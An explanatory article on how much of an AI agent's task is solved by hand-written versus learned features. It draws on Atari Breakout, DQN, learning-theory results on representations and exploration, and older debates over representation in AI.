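# Hand-written and learned features in AI agents: how much of the task the designer has already solved

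## What features are and who supplies them

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. To choose, it needs some description of its situation, and many agents also predict what each possible action would lead to. Engineers can write the description and the prediction rules by hand, or let the program learn them from data. AI researchers have long argued about how much to leave to learning. The choice also affects how to interpret a reported success, because a program that plays a game well may have got most of its knowledge of the game from its designer rather than from learning.

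### The parts of an agent

The raw input at one moment is the *observation*. In Breakout, an Atari game where the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, the observation is one screen image. A *feature* is a quantity computed from the observation and passed to the rest of the agent, such as the column where the ball is. Perception is the step that computes features, and the full set of features is the agent's *representation* of its situation. The rest of the agent works only from the representation, so it cannot recover anything that perception leaves out.

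Perception turns an observation o into a representation, x = φ(o). A *dynamics model*, which many papers call a "world model", predicts the next representation from the current one and a candidate action a, x′ = f(x, a). A *policy* maps the representation to an action, a = π(x). The notation for perception follows *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), which also allows φ to take several past observations as input. Sutton (2022) proposed much the same components in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, plus one that evaluates how well things are going.

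Keeping prediction apart from choice has a practical use. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that anyone who runs the two together cannot tell whether a failure came from a wrong forecast or from a poor decision based on a good one. Some agents have no dynamics model at all and go straight from representation to action. Whichever parts an agent has, each can come from a person or from data:

| Part | Written by hand, for Breakout | Learned |
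|---|---|---|
| Perception, φ | Find the ball-coloured patch of pixels and report its centre | Train the layers of a neural network until their outputs help the agent score |
| Dynamics model, f | Move the ball along its velocity and reverse it at a wall | Fit a network to recorded play |
| Policy, π | Move the paddle toward the ball | Adjust the choice of action according to the score |

A designer who writes a part by hand builds assumptions into the agent before it has any data. Researchers call such an assumption a *prior*, or an inductive bias. For example, the designer of the ball detector in the table assumed that there would be one ball and that its colour would never change.

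### What is left to learn in Breakout

One colour frame of Breakout holds 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. A hand-written detector can pass the agent just five numbers: the ball's column and row, its horizontal and vertical speed, and the paddle's column.

The speeds can't be computed from a single frame, because a still image of the ball looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling. The two cases can call for different actions. This is *aliasing*, where situations that need different actions look identical in the agent's features. The detector avoids it by subtracting the ball's position in the previous frame from its current position, which means the designer has decided that one frame of memory is enough.

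Most of the 100,800 numbers are redundant. As Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) point out in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, the Atari 2600 console had 128 bytes of working memory, which leaves little room for a complicated game. But five numbers leave out the bricks. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimates that about five variables describe Pong, a game with two paddles and a ball, while Breakout needs 15 to 25 because of the brick layout.

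An agent that is given the positions of the ball and paddle has almost nothing left to learn about keeping the ball in play. "Move left if the ball is to the left, right if it is to the right" is a complete policy with no adjustable parts. Gulrez and Mansell (2021) built an agent close to this in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*. Their program converted each frame to black and white, cropped it to the playing area, found the ball and paddle with a standard contour-finding routine, and steered to bring the distance between them to zero. They left every gain (the multiplier that sets how hard the program corrects an error) at 1. With no training frames, the agent's best Breakout score was 862, compared with the human record of 864 listed in the paper. A best score overstates typical performance, but they also report an "average highest score" of 400+ over 500 games, which is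 still high for an agent that has learned nothing.

A designer could also hand-code the ball's dynamics. Suppose the ball is 90 rows above the paddle and moves three rows down and two columns to the right each frame. It will reach the paddle's row in 30 frames, 60 columns to the right, or at the mirror image of that point if a side wall is in the way. The agent can then start moving the paddle to the landing point immediately instead of following the ball.

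The five features are not enough for choosing where to *send* the ball. Good players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and clears bricks from above. An agent with only the five features cannot tell apart two screens that differ only in where the gap is. This seems to have hurt Gulrez and Mansell's agent in the endgame. The game sometimes got stuck with one or two bricks left, and the program then added random movement to break the deadlock, which usually lost a life. With a feature for the remaining bricks, someone could have written a better solution, or an agent could have learned one.

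Processing the image is also the larger part of the task for agents that learn their own visual features. Cuccu and colleagues separated image processing from decision-making in a selection of Atari games. Their encoder built its own dictionary of image fragments during play. The policy networks had only 6 to 18 neurons, but their scores were comparable to those of networks about a hundred times larger. *World Models* (2018) describes an agent that was deliberately divided in a similar way. Its controller is a single linear layer, and nearly all the complexity is in the learned parts that compress the image and predict what comes next.

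### From expert systems to the deep Q-network

AI100's *Does it appear "building in how we think" works*, a chapter of a 2021 report from Stanford's long-running study of AI, describes the history of the argument as a pendulum. In the 1960s and 1970s, founders of the field such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell looked for general problem-solving methods. In the 1980s, expert systems overtook those methods by using specialised knowledge that people coded by hand.

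An expert system is a large collection of if-then rules, drawn mostly from human specialists. One of the best known, XCON, configured customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Its rules ran into the thousands, and whenever the product line changed somebody had to add rules and check that they did not upset the old ones. That upkeep was a standing expense, and it grew with the system. (Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise programs in a loop, have lately begun to take over this sort of chore.)

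Before 2012, many image-recognition systems used features that researchers had designed, such as SIFT and HOG, which summarise the directions of edges in small patches of an image. A learning algorithm then sorted images using those summaries but could not change them. In 2012 a neural network that learned its own features, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The essay *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* notes that the filters in the network's first layer closely resemble the Gabor filters that engineers had traditionally used to find edges and textures.

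Game-playing agents changed a little later. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) gives the example of Pac-Man programs whose networks received the distance to the nearest ghost or pill. For the Atari console, researchers wanted one set of features to serve dozens of games, so they wrote generic ones. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) describes the simplest set, which divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records whether each of 128 colours appears in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that neural networks were widely considered too slow and too inaccurate for games at the time, and that many students who tried anyway had "sadly confirmed" this in their master's theses.

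The deep Q-network, or DQN, from the company DeepMind, changed that view. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes in screen pixels and puts out one number per joystick action, an estimate Q of the future score if the agent takes that action. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training compares the estimate with a target,

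r + γ · max Q(x′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, x′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Each update shifts the network's weights to shrink the gap between the two. The correction runs back through every layer, so the same signal shapes the features and the choice of action together. DQN has no dynamics model.

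In Breakout, DQN averaged 168, a human expert scored 31, and the best of the earlier hand-written feature sets, paired with a learned linear policy, scored 5.2. Gulrez and Mansell also used hand-written features and scored 862. The scores differ because the earlier set had to work for any Atari game, while theirs had to work only for games with a ball and a paddle. Knowing that features are hand-written is therefore not much help in judging how much of a task the designer has solved.

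Two years later Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the method to 49 games with one architecture and one group of settings. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It also found the Breakout tunnel. The price was 50 million frames of experience per game, about 38 days of play. (A handful of good features would cut that bill sharply.)

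### What people still choose when an agent learns from pixels

DQN became the standard example of learning without hand-written features, and it deserves the label compared with earlier work, but its designers still made many decisions. They turned each screen grey, shrank it to 84 × 84 pixels and stacked the last four, which gives 28,224 numbers and lets the agent tell whether a ball is rising or falling. They let the agent act only on every fourth frame. In Space Invaders this made the enemy lasers invisible, because the lasers blink at a matching rate, so the 2013 paper used every third frame for that game. The 2015 version took the maximum of each pixel over two successive frames, because some objects appear only on alternate frames. The designers had to notice both problems to correct for them. They also chose the training settings through informal trials on five games, including Breakout.

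The designer also chooses the architecture. DQN's network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Training sets the contents of the filter, but a person decided that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* argues that when people force a choice of this kind, "we're essentially hard coding a feature."

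Liang and colleagues tested a version of that claim. They wrote fixed features that copy the assumptions in DQN's design: relative positions of objects matter more than absolute ones, movement shows up across successive screens, and small patches of colour are usually objects. They then trained a simple linear learner on those features. Their median trial out of 24 beat DQN's reported score in 21 of 49 games. The comparison is rough, because the DQN paper reported one trial per game and used the best weights from training. In Breakout, their method scored well below DQN. Its score rose from 7.1 to 15.0 when they added movement and to 46.7 when they added better object detection, but Gulrez and Mansell list 401 for DQN. Liang and colleagues suspect that Breakout needs a view of the whole screen, which features built from pairs of objects do not give.

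Norton filled the convolutional filters with random numbers and trained only the layers above. In a fully predictable version of Breakout, three such agents scored between 221 and 351, against 388 for an agent with trained filters. When the emulator repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time, the same three agents scored between 26 and 130. Other agents with random filters, which had practised under random repeats, scored 49 to 63, while the agent with trained filters still scored 298. The comparison included only one agent with trained filters, so the exact gap means little. Still, a good architecture with random filters seems able to score well while the game is predictable, and learned features seem to matter more once the agent has to react.

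In the same experiments, people chose the training data. Norton's random-filter agents did not learn Breakout when random repeats were at full strength from the start. They learned only on a schedule, designed by a person, that raised the randomness as the score improved.

Agents commonly combine hand-written and learned features. *pico-WAM* (2026) describes a small agent with a learned policy and a learned dynamics model. The agent receives a camera-style image and eight numbers its designers chose, including a block's position and the cosine and sine of its angle. According to Echchahed and Castro, engineers in robotics and self-driving often still extract features by hand.

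The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods which exploit computing power win in the long run. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that all the celebrated successes had also taken a lot of human ingenuity. AI100's panel called both extremes straw men, and the Atari evidence supports this view, although the panel's further guess that deep learning's dominance might be ending now looks wrong. Sorting agents into "hand-written" and "learned" is therefore less useful than asking how much of an agent's success comes from its hand-written parts, and what happens when the task no longer meets the conditions those parts assume, for example when the ball changes colour or a second ball appears.

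## What fixed features make easy and what they rule out

Learning theory partly answers both questions. It studies programs much simpler than a game-playing agent, so it is possible to count how many examples a set of features saves and to prove what those features rule out.

Take a program that has to predict one number, such as how far to move the paddle. Theorists usually write x for the raw input (the screen, written o above) and f(x) for the prediction. Hand-written and learned features then give two versions of one formula:

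| | Formula | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | f(x) = w·φ(x) | The weights w |
| Trained features | f(x) = w·φ_θ(x) | The weights w and the settings θ inside the features |

Here φ(x) is the list of k feature values computed from x, and w is a list of k weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the features, such as the numbers in DQN's convolutional filters. DQN has the second form because its last layer takes a weighted sum of what the layers below it compute.

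### Fewer features need fewer examples

Suppose the true answer is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². Linear regression picks the weights that best fit n examples. On top of the noise, which nobody can predict, its average squared error is then about

σ²k/n.

Each of the n examples has its own independent noise. A fit with k adjustable weights can follow that noise in k of n directions, so a share k/n of the noise ends up in the predictions.

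The program needs 100 examples per feature to bring this excess error down to 0.01σ². That is 500 examples for the five hand-written Breakout features and about 10 million for all 100,800 pixel values.

The gap is smaller for real networks. The formula treats every pixel as a separate unknown, but neighbouring pixels mostly change together and many never change. In such cases, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a learner does well with few examples if the answer depends on the patterns that vary most in the data, a property the work calls alignment. A convolutional network also applies the same filters across the image, so it doesn't have to learn what a ball looks like separately at each position. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that some models fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict new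 cases well, which parameter counts alone can't explain.

The formula also assumes that the five features determine the answer, so it understates their error if they don't. If the bricks matter a little, for example, even the best weights on the five features might leave an error of 0.05σ². The total excess error is then 0.05σ² + 5σ²/n, and more examples reduce only the second term. A regression on all the pixels, if they do determine the answer, becomes more accurate than the five features at about two million examples. With fewer examples, the designer's five features are the better choice even though they are incomplete.

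### When the features hide a difference

For an agent that must choose actions, the permanent error can be severe. Suppose the ball is directly above the paddle, and the only features are the columns of the ball and the paddle. In half of such cases the ball is moving left and the agent must go left. In the other half it is moving right and the agent must go right. Both situations produce the same two feature values, so the policy has to treat them alike. If it goes left with probability p, its success rate is

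½·p + ½·(1 − p) = ½.

The p cancels out, so no policy built on these features does better than 50%, no matter how much data there is or how large the network is. An agent that must get ten such choices right in a row will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. When one situation is more common than the other, say 70% to 30%, the best policy always chooses the action that is right in the more common situation, and it is right 70% of the time.

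The fix has to be made in φ. Echchahed and Castro mention recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of earlier observations, as an alternative to stacking frames. Training φ on single frames would not help here, because learned features can recover what a designer left out of φ only if it was in the observation.

Learned features can alias too. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, warn that features trained on one reward may discard what a different task needs. They study agents that learn without any reward, by seeking as much influence over the future as possible. Part of such an agent's representation groups situations by how the agent can reach them. In one example, the agent stands next to a door that is open half the time by chance. The same actions lead to the open door and to the locked one, so this part of the representation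 merges the two, although the agent can do much more when the door is open. A second part groups situations by what the agent can do next, so it keeps them separate. Bastankhah and colleagues argue that grouping situations by how the agent can reach them is the right choice for describing a goal.

### Which situations an agent can safely merge

Merging situations is often the purpose of a feature. A ball detector that ignores the score display merges all screens that differ only in the score, and this does no harm. The theory of *state abstraction* works out which mergers are harmless. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier proposals into one scheme. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) The same three researchers summarise the results in *Transferring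 State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They compare five rules for merging, from strict to loose, and ask whether planning and Q-learning (the method behind DQN, here with a simple table of values) still find the best policy:

| Merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next states for every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
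| The value of every action under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May never settle, but its choices are optimal |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can settle on a worse policy |

The last row is surprising because an agent can choose badly after merging two situations that call for the same action. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. Opening the left-hand door loses 2 points and leads to a room where pressing a button earns 10. Opening the right-hand door loses nothing, and the button in its room earns 1. Pressing the button is correct in both rooms, so the loosest rule merges them. The agent then has a single value for "the room with a button" and finds that both doors lead there, so it opens the right-hand door and gets 1 point instead of 8.

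These features can still express the best policy (left door, then button), but they break the calculation of values. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search among policies directly may still succeed, so whether a set of features is good enough depends partly on the learning algorithm that uses it.

One experiment used a small grid world with four variables: the agent's two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action required both coordinates and the colour. Preserving only the best action and its value required just the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone required just one coordinate. Planning with that one coordinate produced a policy that failed in the full task.

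Exact rules of this kind have limited use when no two situations are quite alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that an agent can also merge situations that are merely similar, and that the resulting loss is bounded if they are similar enough. A designer can therefore leave out small details, but some details that look small to the designer have a large effect on the value of an action, and leaving those out causes problems.

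### Barron's comparison

Fixed features can also fail without hiding anything, simply because the task would need too many of them. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a well-known result of this type. It concerns functions of d input numbers that do not oscillate too much. To measure oscillation, Barron breaks a function f into waves and computes

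C_f = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω,

where ω is the frequency of a wave and f̂(ω) its strength. Fast, strong waves make C_f large. The result covers functions for which C_f is below some limit.

A network with one layer of n units can approximate any such function with a squared error of at most a constant times C_f²/n. Each unit is a smooth step whose position and direction can be adjusted in training. If only the weights can be adjusted, no choice of n fixed features can make the error fall faster than order n^(−2/d) for every function in the class.

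With d = 10, the second rate is n^(−1/5). Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 requires 10 trained units or 100,000 fixed features. These counts are illustrative because the constant in the lower bound is tiny. The growth rates are more reliable. Halving the error bound requires twice as many trained units or 32 times as many fixed features.

The proof for fixed features relies on the fact that functions of many variables include very many unrelated waves of similar frequency. Given 2n of these waves, weighted sums of n fixed features can capture, on average, at most half of each wave's squared size, so they must miss at least half for at least one wave. Trained units avoid this limit because they can adapt to the particular wave being fitted. To get the upper bound on the error of trained units, Barron writes the function as an average over infinitely many possible units and draws n of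 them at random. The error then shrinks like 1/n for the same reason that a larger opinion poll is more accurate.

The lower bound applies to features that the designer fixed before knowing which function in the class they would have to fit. It does not apply to a ball detector for Breakout, because its designer looked at Breakout first. The generic Atari features that Liang and colleagues wrote for dozens of games are much closer to what the theorem describes.

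Barron noted that C_f can itself grow exponentially with d, in which case the network also needs an enormous number of units, although the paper lists many functions for which C_f stays moderate. More importantly, the theorem guarantees that good settings for the units exist, but Barron knew of no training method proven to find them in a reasonable time.

Training the units also requires data. With N examples and n units, the error bound is a multiple of C_f²/n + (nd/N) log N, so adding units reduces the first term and increases the second. Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* shows that with the best n, the bound shrinks roughly like 1/√N, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much data. A regression on the right fixed features needs only ten times as much, so a designer who knows those features still has an advantage over one who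 trains the units.

### Networks whose features barely move

A network with adjustable features does not necessarily adjust them. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied networks that fit their training data while their weights hardly change. In this "lazy" regime a simple approximation holds throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

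θ now stands for all the network's weights and θ₀ for their starting values. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. It depends on the input x but doesn't change during training, so it is a list of fixed features, one per weight, and θ − θ₀ takes the place of w. This is the first formula again, with features that come from the network's architecture and random starting weights.

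The cause is scale. If someone multiplies a network's output by a large number α, weight changes of order 1/α are enough to fit the data, and the features have hardly moved by the time the fit is good. Chizat and colleagues raised α from 1 to 10 million for a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell and then levelled off. They also trained wider networks in both regimes and compared them with published results for classifiers on fixed features:

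| Method | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| ResNet, lazy | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.7% |
| Features designed in advance | 82.3% |
| Random features | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, normal training | 89.7% |
| ResNet, normal training | 91.0% |

Normally trained networks did best, but hand-designed features beat the lazy networks by more than 20 points. Some of that gap comes from difficulty in training, since the lazy networks reached only 55% and 61% on their own training images. Another group got 77.4% on test images from a lazy network with a specially designed architecture. Even so, a deep network's features are not always better than an engineer's.

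Theorists first noticed lazy training, in which a network's features barely change, in extremely wide networks, but width alone doesn't cause it. In a two-layer network with m units, the outcome depends on how the designer scales the sum of the units. Dividing by √m leads to lazy training as m grows, while dividing by m lets the features keep changing. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* likewise attributes lazy training to the choice of parametrisation.

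Recent papers identify more factors that determine whether a network trains lazily or learns features. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) names the size of the starting weights, the scale of the output layer and the learning rate. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the balance of starting weights between layers produces a continuum from lazy training to strong feature learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) counts a network of m units as lazy while no unit's weights have moved by more than 1/√m. It proves that random errors in the training labels push all the units past that limit with high probability. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) treat the contrast between the two regimes as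 one of the field's most useful simplifications, but acknowledge that people still find most training methods by trial and error.

Anyone who wants to credit an agent's success to learned features should check that the features changed during training. Chizat and colleagues tested this by measuring what share of a network's units switched on for the same inputs before and after training. A share close to 100% suggests that the network kept the features it started with.

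### How much data it takes to find a feature

When features do change during training, the next question is how many examples it takes to learn useful ones. Most of the recent theory uses an artificial task in which the input is a list of d random numbers and the answer depends on only one or a few weighted combinations of them. Learning the features means finding those combinations. This is a bit like learning a video game in which the screen has thousands of pixels but only the ball's position matters.

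Methods with fixed features do badly at this task when the answer is a complicated function of the combination. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) reports that kernel methods, which are regressions on a large fixed set of features, need about d^p examples if the answer is a polynomial of degree p. About d^(s/2+2) examples are enough for a network that learns the combination, where s is at most p and measures how hard it is to detect the combination from the answers. With d = 100, p = 6 and s = 2, and ignoring constants, that is a trillion examples for the kernel method and a million for the network. For simple functions, the network's guarantee is no better than the kernel's, and with p = s = 2 it is worse, at d³ examples compared with d².

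Other results are more favourable to networks. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that standard networks can come close to the smallest number of examples that any method would need, and for many of these tasks that number grows only about as fast as d. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculated the constant that multiplies d. In their main example the answer is the square of the hidden combination, which removes the sign, so an ordinary linear regression finds nothing. The best algorithms known begin to find the combination at 0.5 examples per input. For a single neuron trained from a random start, Montanari and Wang predicted a threshold of about 6, and simulations with up to 4,000 inputs matched this. With 1,000 inputs, the neuron would need about 6,000 examples, compared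 with 500 for the best algorithms. A designer who already knew the combination could write it down and would not need examples to find it.

In their analysis, gradient descent at first reduces the training error without getting closer to the hidden combination, so the neuron is memorising. If the number of examples is above a threshold, the error surface then develops a downhill direction toward the combination, the neuron follows it, and performance on new data improves abruptly. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Close to the threshold the wait becomes very long, and someone who stopped training early would wrongly conclude that the network couldn't learn the feature. The threshold is a rigorous result, but the claim that gradient descent goes on to follow the downhill direction is a hypothesis supported by simulations.

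All of this assumes unstructured inputs. Real screens are highly structured, so it is unclear how far the thresholds apply to them.

### Good features and the cost of exploration

The counts so far apply when someone supplies examples with correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent has to find out which actions earn rewards, and even with good features this may take many attempts. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, using a task shaped like a branching tree. The agent goes left or right at each of H levels, and exactly one of the 2^(H−1) end points carries a reward. With H = 20 there are 524,288 end points, and an agent that tries them one at a time needs about 262,000 attempts on average.

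Good features do not shorten this search. Du and colleagues give every state a random direction in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are states, and these directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. If w is the direction of the winning end point, then w·φ(x) is close to 1 there and close to 0 everywhere else, so a weighted sum of the features predicts the value of each state with a small error. But the agent can't find the right w without first finding the reward. The same features would fit equally well if the reward were somewhere else, so they don't help the agent locate it, and neither does a complete map of the tree.

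The result is worse for policies. With a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, one weight per level is enough to express the best policy exactly, but finding it still takes a search exponential in H.

Breakout is much easier than this tree, because the score goes up with every brick and the agent soon gets evidence about which actions work. The same paper also lists conditions under which the number of attempts grows only as a power of H. One is that the task has no randomness and the features predict the value of actions exactly. An approximation error of order √(H/d), where d is now the number of features, can be enough to make the number of attempts exponential again. Another condition is that the agent can watch an expert. It then only has to learn from examples to copy the right action at each level, and a good set of features reduces the amount of data it needs.

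## Hand-written perception and how much of a task it solves

The theory takes the features as given, but in practice someone has to write the program that computes them. For a simple Atari game, that program is short, and it works because its author has studied the game.

### From pixels to a moving ball

Suppose a designer wants the position and speed of the ball in Breakout and has looked up the ball's colour. A typical detector works in five steps:

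1. Go through the frame and mark every pixel whose red, green and blue values are close enough to the ball's colour. This is a colour threshold.
2. Start from one marked pixel, add the marked pixels that touch it, then the ones that touch those, until there are none left to add. The result is a connected region, which counts as one object. Repeat for any marked pixels left over.
3. Find the smallest rectangle around each region, its bounding box. If a region covers rows 100 to 103 and columns 60 and 61, the centre of its box is at row 101.5, column 60.5.
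4. Do the same in the next frame, and match each box to the nearest box of the same kind in the previous frame.
5. Subtract the old centre from the new one. If the new centre is at row 104.5, column 62.5, the ball is moving three rows down and two columns to the right per frame.

None of these steps learns from data. Each one relies on something the designer knows about the game and fails if the game changes in that respect:

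| Step | What the designer assumes | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour threshold | The ball always has this colour and nothing else does | The ball turns blue, or the score display turns ball-coloured |
| Connected regions | One object is one unbroken patch | The ball touches a brick of the same colour, or has a stripe across it |
| Bounding box | Position and size are all that matters about a shape | A maze, whose box covers the whole screen |
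| Matching | Objects move less per frame than the distance between them | A second ball, or a ball that blinks |
| Velocity | Objects move steadily between frames | A bounce between two frames, or a scrolling background |

Mistakes in the first two steps are fairly easy to notice, because the detector reports no ball or too many. Matching can go wrong without that sign. Suppose one ball is at column 50 and moving right at 8 columns per frame, while another is at column 60 and moving left at the same speed. One frame later they are at columns 58 and 52. The detector matches 52 to 50 and 58 to 60, so it swaps the balls and reports that both are moving at 2 columns per frame. A bounce causes a similar error. If a ball falling at 3 rows per frame hits the paddle after 1 row, it rises 2 rows in the rest of that frame, and the detector reports an upward speed of 1 row per frame instead of 3.

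In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) wrote colour-based detectors for 46 Atari games and added rules about where objects can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is the same orange as the score. The detector tells them apart because the paddle always stays between the two white lines, where the score never appears.

Liang and colleagues wanted one detector for all games, so they couldn't use rules like that. They treated each patch of a single colour as an object. Many Atari objects consist of several nearby patches, so they also counted pixels as touching if they lay in the same 6 × 6 square. A smaller square splits objects into pieces, and a larger one merges neighbouring objects. They chose 6 after an informal search on nine games. The number of patches per frame ranged from 6 in Pong to 412 in the tank game Battle Zone.

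### Reading objects from the game's memory

OCAtari can also skip the image and read the objects from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Either way, the agent receives a list that gives each object's category, position, size and colour. Reading memory is about 50 times faster than searching the image for colours, so it appeals to researchers who want to study decisions rather than vision.

Somebody first has to find out what the bytes mean. Delfosse and colleagues tracked objects with the colour detector while people and programs played each game, and looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched the screen. Some games store positions in awkward forms. River Raid stores some positions as a grid point plus an offset, and Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category code.

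The list can contain more than a player sees. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and the memory reader keeps listing them while they are invisible. An agent trained on this list doesn't have to remember where a ghost was, although a human player does.

A hand-written list of objects can also leave out information the agent needs. OCAtari defines objects as small things the agent can interact with, so walls count as background. This does little harm in Pong, where an agent can learn where the edges are. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze determines which moves are possible, but it isn't stored in the game's memory in a form that Delfosse and colleagues could extract. An agent could learn a fixed maze by bumping into its walls. If the maze changed between levels, though, the same list of objects could call for different moves, which is another case of aliasing.

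### The argument that choosing the representation is the hard part

Brooks criticised ready-made descriptions of this kind in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). An AI program of the time might solve a puzzle in which a hungry person has to reach a banana, but it was given facts such as "a person can stand on a chair" and did not have to pick them out of everything a real room contains. Brooks argued that picking out the relevant facts is the part that requires intelligence, and that researchers did this themselves and left the program only a search. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical essay with the same title, quotes his conclusion that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for the largest parts of an intelligent system. Brooks built robots that connected sensors to movement in layers, such as one for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering.

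*Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) replied to Brooks that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its perception is tuned to the properties that matter for its task, but only up to a limit. The reply also weakens Brooks's contrast, because someone has to do the tuning. For example, a designer who makes a robot turn when its sonar reading drops below some distance has chosen a feature.

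A year later David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made the case against two particular programs. BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others, rediscovered scientific laws from tables of numbers. Its best-known result was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. BACON's rules are simple. If two columns rise together, compute their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, compute their product. If a column is constant, report a law. With distances in units of the Earth's distance and times in years, the search goes like this:

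| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

BACON finds Kepler's third law in three steps from each planet's distance from the sun (D) and orbital period (P). D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is constant. Kepler, however, had many kinds of observations and many ways to interpret them, and much of his work was finding out which quantities to compare. BACON's designers already knew the law and gave the program only the two quantities it relates.

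The other program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), finds analogies. It takes two lists of statements and pairs those that express the same relation, such as "the sun attracts the planet" and "the nucleus attracts the electron". Each item on one side can match only one item on the other, and SME prefers matches that form a large connected system. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that people had already reduced the solar system and the atom to short lists of the relevant facts, which made the analogy nearly obvious. They concluded that perception "cannot be separated from other cognitive processes even in principle", and predicted that rigid, hand-written representations would eventually prove to be "a dead end".

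They preferred Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should aabbcc change to?" Copycat builds its description of the strings while it compares them, so it may come to treat aa as a single unit because that makes a better match with a.

In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, SME's developers replied that perception and comparison affect each other but can still be studied separately (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998). The lungs and the circulation also depend on each other, and physiologists learn a lot by studying them separately. In one experiment the paper cites, people who compared an ambiguous drawing of a hand with a three-pronged one said that both had three prongs, while people who compared it with a four-pronged one said that both had four. Forbus and colleagues suggest that the viewer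 makes a first match from a rough description, then looks again to answer questions the match raises, and that each stage can be a separate module.

They also had a working example, PHINEAS, which showed that a program with a separate matching module can build new representations. PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, but it had no theory of heat. It found a stored case of liquid flowing until two pressures were equal, used SME to match the two cases, and proposed a new process in which temperature takes the place of pressure. It then filled in missing details, such as what counts as a path for the flow, and tested the result by simulation.

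Forbus and colleagues said of hand-coding that SME's inputs usually included irrelevant statements and misleading matches, and that other programs had computed some of these inputs. They also pointed out that Copycat starts from a symbolic description of three strings and doesn't see the letters themselves. Its designers fixed by hand which concepts may stand in for each other and how readily.

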